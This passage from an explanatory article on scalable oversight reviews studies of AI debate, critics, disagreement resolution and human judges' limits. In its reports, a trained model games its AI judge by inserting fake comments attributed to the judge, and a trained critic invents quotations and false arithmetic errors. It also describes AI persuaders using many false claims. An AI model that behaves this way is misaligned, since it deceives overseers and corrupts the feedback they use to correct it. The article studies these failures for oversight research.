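This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairs, and the three successful ones were also the most capable. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which matters more. A company could still apply the idea by measuring both conditions on problems with known answers before relying on a critic.

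The speeches after the critic's opening made no measurable difference. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict after short and full debates between 94% and 99% of the time. A single independent critique was as useful as the whole exchange and took less compute to produce. The study is therefore stronger evidence that a good critic helps judges than that debate between rivals does.

### Looking for the disputed point together

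In *disagreement resolution*, a protocol from Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the two AIs work together. It works as follows:

1. Two models answer a question independently.
2. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and looks for the *crux*, the particular premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each either keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and explains why.
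4. They repeat this for up to five rounds and stop if they agree.
5. A weaker model reads the exchange and gives the final answer.

The researchers tested this on expert-level multiple-choice questions, using only those on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. They report an average improvement of 12.9%, which is a difference in percentage points between the judges' accuracy with this protocol and their accuracy with standard debate. These are the averages over all the conditions:

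| Source of the answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a standard debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after reading two independent consultants | 57.0% |
| Judge after disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate consultant alone | 64.6% |

Exactly one consultant was right each time, so a judge who chose between them by flipping a coin would score 50%. Standard debate did no better, so it is a weak baseline. The new protocol scored about five points higher than the setup with two independent consultants, who never read each other's arguments. Always accepting the more accurate consultant's original answer would have worked slightly better than the new protocol, although a judge may not know in advance which consultant that is.

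The average also combines very different results for the two pairs of consultants. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but by only 4.3 points with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. For the second pair, independent consultants worked better than either protocol. GPT-4o changed its answer in about 86% of its moves, sometimes from wrong to right and sometimes from right to wrong.

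The judge contributed very little, because the consultants agreed in at least 96% of cases and the GPT-4o-mini judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have come from what Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, in which both consultants agree on the wrong answer.

In the payment example, Alice and Bob might narrow their disagreement to whether last week's test used as much traffic as a sale brings. The manager could then settle it by reading one line of the test record. But if Bob concedes because Alice sounds certain, the manager sees two AIs agree that engineers have tested the patch under heavy load, so she has less reason to check the record than before.

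The protocol assumes that the consultants follow instructions and reason honestly. Rewarding them for agreement during training would bring back the risk of collusion that Irving and colleagues wanted to avoid. Jiang and colleagues did no training, so their experiment doesn't show how serious that risk would be.

### Training models to win debates

None of the studies above trained the debaters. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. The model first imitated transcripts of earlier debates and then practised against itself, writing two alternative speeches at each turn. Training favoured the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side.

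The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers had trained on human verdicts. Without that training, the model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. The researchers also trained a consultant to persuade the judge without an opponent. It convinced the judge 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

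After training, the debater quoted nearly twice as much of the story as before. The consultant seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first. The versions of the debater that did well with the first judge also did well with a different one. This was much less true of the consultant, which suggests that it had learned to exploit the first judge.

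They then compared four ways of presenting the arguments:

| What the judge reads | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points in the gap between one consultant and a debate came from the judge hearing a case for each answer. This supports the suggestion from the human experiments that an opponent helps mainly by supplying evidence the other side left out. The other two points could come from rebuttals or from the different training that debaters and consultants received, though Arnesen and colleagues found little sign that the judge used the rebuttals.

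### How training against a weak judge goes wrong

In *reward hacking*, a model learns to exploit its judge's mistakes. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, saw this when they trained a small model to write short stories, with the same small model as the grader. A much stronger model stood in for a human expert. The scores it gave the stories rose at first but began to fall within a few hundred training steps.

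To fix this, they collected new written feedback from the expert at intervals and retrained the grader on it. For the stories, this achieved about 80% of the improvement that came from training directly on the expert's scores, with up to 20 times fewer expert evaluations. The method works only as long as an expert can judge the work.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, left the judge unchanged and gave it a critic. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge replaces human raters. (Zachary Kenton was also a lead author of the 2024 study.) Their main experiment used mathematics problems:

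1. Alice writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads it and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is r, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.
5. Training adjusts the model to earn more reward in both roles.

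Alice and Bob were the same model, from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with different instructions. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The debating model began slightly below that level but soon surpassed it. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

### The judge's accuracy during training

The team tracked the judge with the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 when verdicts have no relation to the truth. Let TP be the number of correct answers approved, TN wrong answers rejected, FP wrong answers approved and FN correct answers rejected. Then

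MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

In the earlier table of 100 patches, the manager's MCC is 0.35 in the first row and 0 in the second, where she approves more patches but praise convinces her equally often whether a patch is good or bad.

Something similar happened when Alice trained without Bob. Her reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and after an early peak she solved fewer problems correctly. She had learned to insert fake comments attributed to the judge or Bob. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

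With Bob present, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and Alice's accuracy did not collapse. Her peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob. When a program checked her final answers against the correct ones and supplied the reward, she reached 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the AI judge alone and training with the automatic check.

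The reported 99.9% probability that debate is better is overconfident, as the researchers acknowledge, because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the lasting accuracy more important than the two-point improvement, since a developer without correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Alice also learned more slowly in the debates, because the team cut each training adjustment to a quarter of its size and used half of each batch to train Bob. Slower learning may explain part of the delay in reward hacking, but not the higher peak.

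Debate's accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the training steps. To see whether Alice and Bob were still improving, the researchers matched each against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Neither improved consistently after roughly that point. The researchers don't know why accuracy levelled off below what automatic checking reached.

### A critic that learned to mislead

In early experiments, Bob could write as much as he liked. His critiques grew much longer, and he won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long text. He must therefore have been persuading the judge to reject many correct solutions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think that a critic trained this way will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

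Bob had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment, and received less reward when he exceeded it. The limit kept the contest balanced but left him less room to explain a subtle error. At 150 words, he began to use bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the contest.

The usual instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions and warned him against misleading the judge. But his reward gave him no reason to obey, since it was higher whenever Alice lost. Early in training he often conceded that she was right. Later he objected to almost every good solution and raised trivial ambiguities in the wording of problems.

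Bob's objections became worse when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply helped the judge stay accurate for longer, and her own accuracy was nearly as high as in debates with the stronger judge. But her replies also relied on capital letters and accusations against Bob. Letting her reply brought no advantage with the stronger judge.

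Replies also made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, where the critic was untrained and the successful judges checked its claims. A reply may matter mainly when the critic has learned to invent objections and the judge can't detect this alone. The step ∃z in the earlier formula is meant to address this situation.

In another test with the weakened judge, the team instructed Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to push the judge towards the wrong verdict. Training led Alice to ignore her instructions and solve the problems, but Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors and the judge kept accepting them. Alice still improved about as much as she did with an ordinary Bob, so a developer who looked only at her answers would not notice how misleading the critiques were.

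Debate training doesn't always stop the critic from misleading the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues in which a similar method made answers more accurate, but the critic increasingly deceived the judge with false objections. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve before training, and they restricted the model's private reasoning. Either difference might explain the result.

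### Convincing the judge of the truth

To find out whether Bob could do better, the team kept Alice fixed and used the correct answers to train him in two ways. One version rewarded him for correctly labelling her solution as right or wrong. The other rewarded him when the judge reached the correct verdict, so he had to support Alice when she was right and refute her when she was wrong.

Bob learned to label the solutions reasonably well, but was slow to learn to persuade the judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that its verdicts were too hard to change. They think convincing a judge of the truth is considerably harder to learn than pointing out mistakes or exploiting the judge's blind spots.

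This matters for good actions because ordinary debate never rewards Bob for defending them. If the payment patch works and the manager doubts it, she depends on Alice to defend it, while Bob gains if she keeps doubting. Rewarding Bob for a correct verdict would remove that incentive, but it requires ground truth during training, and in this experiment it worked slowly. The published results don't separate the solutions Bob had to defend from those he had to attack, so they don't show whether defending or attacking was harder.

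The judge's instructions left another gap. The judge had to decide only whether Alice's final answer was correct, so if the answer was right, Alice was supposed to win even when Bob found a real flaw in her reasoning. Because a flaw alone didn't settle the verdict, the judge might have to solve the problem itself. A misleading argument for a correct answer could also earn full reward, like the false sentence about load testing.

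## What the human judge must be able to do

Recursive evaluation and debate both end with a person making a judgement, and both fail if that person is wrong too often. In 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell called on social scientists to study how well people judge debates. They suggested that debate makes judges much more capable only if the judges start above some minimum ability. Only experiments with people can show whether human judges meet that minimum.

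### Deciding the last disputed point

A debate narrows to one small dispute that the judge must settle, such as whether a test record shows an ordinary day's traffic. Recursive evaluation requires more of these decisions, because people rate the assistants' work at every level. In either protocol, the AIs' skill can't make up for a judge who gets the final point wrong.

Fact-checking gives a rough idea of how well people do this. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide whether single sentences from an AI's replies were accurate. More careful raters had already supplied the ground truth for all 1,918 sentences. The participants could search the web, and on average they were right 75.1% of the time.

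The smallest point debaters can dispute is about one sentence long. If judges were right about the last point in a debate 75% of the time, a quarter of such debates would end in the wrong verdict even with perfect debaters. Real debaters would supply evidence, which should help the judges.

### Judging the argument and not the delivery

The judge should decide based on what each side has shown, regardless of which side sounds surer. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well people resist a skilled persuader. Participants in the UK rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated it again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a person or an AI.

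The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the debaters moved people 8.3 points towards the statement, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. Forty-three debaters then had about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, but they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

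The AI's lead over the human persuaders probably came from the amount of information it gave. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly that length and speed, the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Sounding sure doesn't explain the lead, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than the human persuaders did.

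People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied. Knowing more about the issue seemed to protect them only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed people and 7.0 points among less-informed ones.

Among people the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that later decline wouldn't help a manager who has to decide tonight.

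### One speaker or two

Hackenburg and colleagues measured one-sided persuasion, which is a different test from judging between two opponents. Participants reported their own opinions on political positions, so someone who moved towards one hadn't necessarily made a mistake. Most importantly, no opponent challenged the persuader's false claims.

A debate judge hears two speakers of similar skill, so their persuasiveness may largely cancel out. The experiment therefore can't show how often the judge would choose the wrong side. It is a better guide to consultancy, or to a single critic who praises a patch.

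Judges probably can't be relied on to spot false claims by themselves, so debate needs an opponent who points them out. But an opponent may not be enough. If Alice makes 37 claims and Bob has room to rebut three, a judge who counts the other 34 in Alice's favour will reward whoever writes more. Equal word limits reduce this problem, but a debater can still fill the space with many weakly supported claims. The original rules of debate discourage this, but only if the judge is willing to let one refuted argument decide the debate even when the other 34 claims look impressive.

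### Setting aside prior belief

A judge who expects the AI to be right may read everything in its favour. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied this with 106 freelancers, who each received 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants went through four steps:

1. They gave the probability that each answer was correct.
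2. They read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was right most of the time but not always.
3. They revised their probabilities.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final probability.

Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after the research, which should have made them doubt those answers. They still moved towards GPT-4's answer less than when it was right. Their notes suggest that their confidence rose because many of them treated finding nothing against an answer as support for it. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

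Participants' final accuracy was 74% without the list of research questions and 73% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so participants who spent up to 16 hours on research would have done about as well by copying its answers. The list was also poor, since experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions for the questions GPT-4 got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

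A preliminary experiment with 192 other people came closer to being a debate by showing half of them a GPT-3.5 argument for each answer. Those people were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues stress that their results come from simple protocols and are limited evidence about stronger ones, such as debates with several turns.

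In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a chatbot did better than both the chatbot and people working alone. A reanalysis found that, on factual questions, people who asked the chatbot nothing did best. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the chatbot's when they didn't.

Deferring to the AI can produce good scores without any judging. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, so she scores 65% alone. If the AI is right 75% of the time on every kind of question, she can score 82.5% by deferring to it whenever she doesn't know. But she never catches an AI mistake on a question she couldn't have answered herself, and those are the questions that need oversight.

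A debate can be arranged so that the judge doesn't know which side the AI under test would choose. Recursive evaluation can't easily hide this, because the judge sees the action she is evaluating. Recchia and colleagues point out that even when the choice is hidden, a judge who thinks highly of a model may guess what it would say and lean that way before hearing any arguments.

### When silence counts as evidence

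In a debate, the judge should give weight to an important objection that the other side can't answer. But she first has to ask whether the other side could have answered the objection if it were false.

The same reasoning applies to the people who searched online and found nothing. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time and research never turns up evidence against a right answer. If 20 minutes of research would expose 20% of wrong answers, finding nothing raises the chance that the AI is right from 75% to only 79%. If the research would expose 80% of wrong answers, the chance rises to 94%. The participants knew little about surgery or evidence law, so they were probably closer to the first case.

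A debater may be silent because the exchange ended too soon, as happened in some of the debates where Michael and colleagues recorded a wrong verdict. The judge can fix that by asking for another round, but another round won't help against an obfuscated argument.

In recursive evaluation, the critic's objection may go unanswered only because no assistant was assigned to answer it, so the lack of an answer is much weaker evidence than it would be in a debate. The judge therefore has to request a check of the objection before she counts the lack of an answer as evidence.

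### Which AI help improves judges

Jain and colleagues also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time overall. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time.

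The researchers then showed different parts of the fact-checker's work to separate groups of people. The table compares each group's results on those 280 sentences with the results of people who had no help.

| What people saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better (71.3% → 79.3%) | No clear change (61.5% → 64.0%) |
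| Verdict alone | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | Better (71.3% → 86%) | Worse |
| All of these and confidence | Better (71.3% → 84%) | Worse |
| A full case for each side | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the quotations with search results improved accuracy overall. The AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people most when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. People relied on the AI too much even when they could see that its confidence was low.

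The one-turn debate in the last row avoided over-reliance but didn't make people more accurate. Jain and colleagues had not trained their model to argue both sides, and the debate was twice as long as the next longest kind of help, so people may have ignored it. Still, the result fits the earlier suggestion that an opponent helps mainly by producing evidence. It gives the manager a reason to ask for the line in the test record before reading anyone's opinion of it.

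Quotations no longer helped in a later round with the same pool of people, who had by then had more practice. Unassisted accuracy on all the sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Showing people the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were with no help. A company would therefore need to keep testing its judging tools as its judges improve.

### Keeping attention over many cases

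Google DeepMind's 2025 safety strategy describes human judges as good at reasoning but limited in patience and attention. Judging a debate is harder than ordinary rating because the judge has to work out which of two opposing arguments is correct.

Recchia and colleagues' participants spent 20 minutes on each question. If the manager spent that long on each of 1,000 patches a month, she would need 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Recursive evaluation would take more time, because people also have to rate the assistants.

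These experiments don't show how well judges perform under such a workload. Jain and colleagues analysed at most the first 42 ratings from each person in an experiment, to keep fast raters from dominating the results. People improved with practice between rounds, but a more skilled judge can still miss a flaw at the end of a long day.

### Withholding a verdict

Sometimes the right decision is to wait. Suppose that installing a bad patch costs ten times as much as a delay, installing a good one costs nothing, and the delay would settle the question. If p is the chance that the patch is good, the manager should install it now only if

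10(1 − p) < 1,

which means that p must be above 90%. In the earlier example, patches that she approved after checking the critique had an 86% chance of being good. She should wait, even though the patch is probably fine.

There is little evidence that people are good at recognizing when they should abstain. When Parrish and colleagues rewarded judges for abstaining if they were unsure, about 13% of the verdicts were still wrong. Jain and colleagues let participants answer that they couldn't confidently assess a sentence, but asked them to avoid that answer and scored it as an error, which gave people a reason to guess.

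An AI judge can also leave a verdict to people when its confidence is low. When the researchers passed the 280 low-confidence sentences to people and used the AI's verdict for the rest, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

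### How to word the judge's instructions

The judge's instructions determine what the debaters learn to do. In the payment example, a judge asked only whether the patch works may reward Alice despite her false claim about load testing.

Telling judges to be careful may not be enough. Jain and colleagues warned people in several places that the AI's summary and evidence could be misleading and that its rating could be wrong, but people still relied on the AI too much. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants knew that the AI was usually right, and at least one gave this as the reason for accepting a wrong answer.

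More specific instructions might work better. They could require the manager to name the disputed claim and the record that settles it before giving a verdict, and let the manager choose "unresolved" without penalty if no record settles it. Researchers would still have to test whether this helps.

### Substitutes for the judge

Samuel Albanie, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's strategy, told Filan in *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that good human oversight with AI help is likely to be "extraordinarily expensive". Developers therefore want to get as much as possible out of each human judgement.

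A reward model can be used to predict the judge's verdicts, but it also learns people's consistent mistakes. In an online discussion of the complementarity research, a critic argued that if an AI could accurately predict a committee's decisions, the committee wouldn't need to meet. The researchers replied that people would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate.

Dividing the work between people and an AI has a similar weakness, because people can't correct mistakes in cases they aren't asked to review. In the best version of Jain and colleagues' method, people given quotations judged the 280 hard sentences by majority vote, and overall accuracy reached 91.3%. The published figures imply that about 125 of the roughly 167 remaining errors were in sentences the AI had judged alone.

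A company can also select or train its judges. Practice may explain much of the rise from 75.1% to 82.7%, though the people who kept taking part may also have been better judges to begin with. Selecting judges by background looks less promising as a defence against persuasion, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 groups they examined.

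Using several judges helps, but less than it would if their mistakes were independent. If five people were each right 75% of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Jain and colleagues had an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, and the majority was right 80.6% of the time. The raters tended to get the same sentences wrong, probably because some sentences are hard for almost everyone.

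The last substitute is an earlier AI. Google DeepMind's researchers suggest that developers could use the previous generation of a model, already aligned, to judge the next one. The researchers call this *bootstrapping*. A reader of their online summary objected that no current model is fully aligned, so the new model would be at most as well aligned as its predecessor, and probably less. The reader also thought it reasonable to assume that a human judge wants the truth, but not that an AI judge does.

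Another participant replied that the new model could be better than the old one. A more capable model is better at finding situations in which a model would misbehave, and developers can train its successor on them. That is plausible, but developers would still need a way to recognise misbehaviour that the older model misses.

### What the manager decides alone

Even after Bob has quoted the test record in the debate about the payment patch, the manager still has several decisions to make:

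- **What the question is.** If she asks only about the double charges, she may never hear about the load test.
- **Whether to trust the record.** She or an engineer has to confirm that it is genuine and belongs to this version of the patch.
- **Whether the difference in traffic matters.** Bob can show her the number of payments per minute, but she has to compare it with the sale she expects.
- **Which harm is worse.** Another night of double charges will anger some customers, while a failed sale could cost far more. The AIs can estimate both, but the company has to decide how much risk it will accept.
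- **Whether she knows enough.** She can install the patch, reject it, or wait for a load test, and a persuasive debate may make waiting feel unnecessary.
- **What to check when nobody objects.** If Alice and Bob had both praised the patch, she would have had to decide whether to ask an engineer to look at it anyway.
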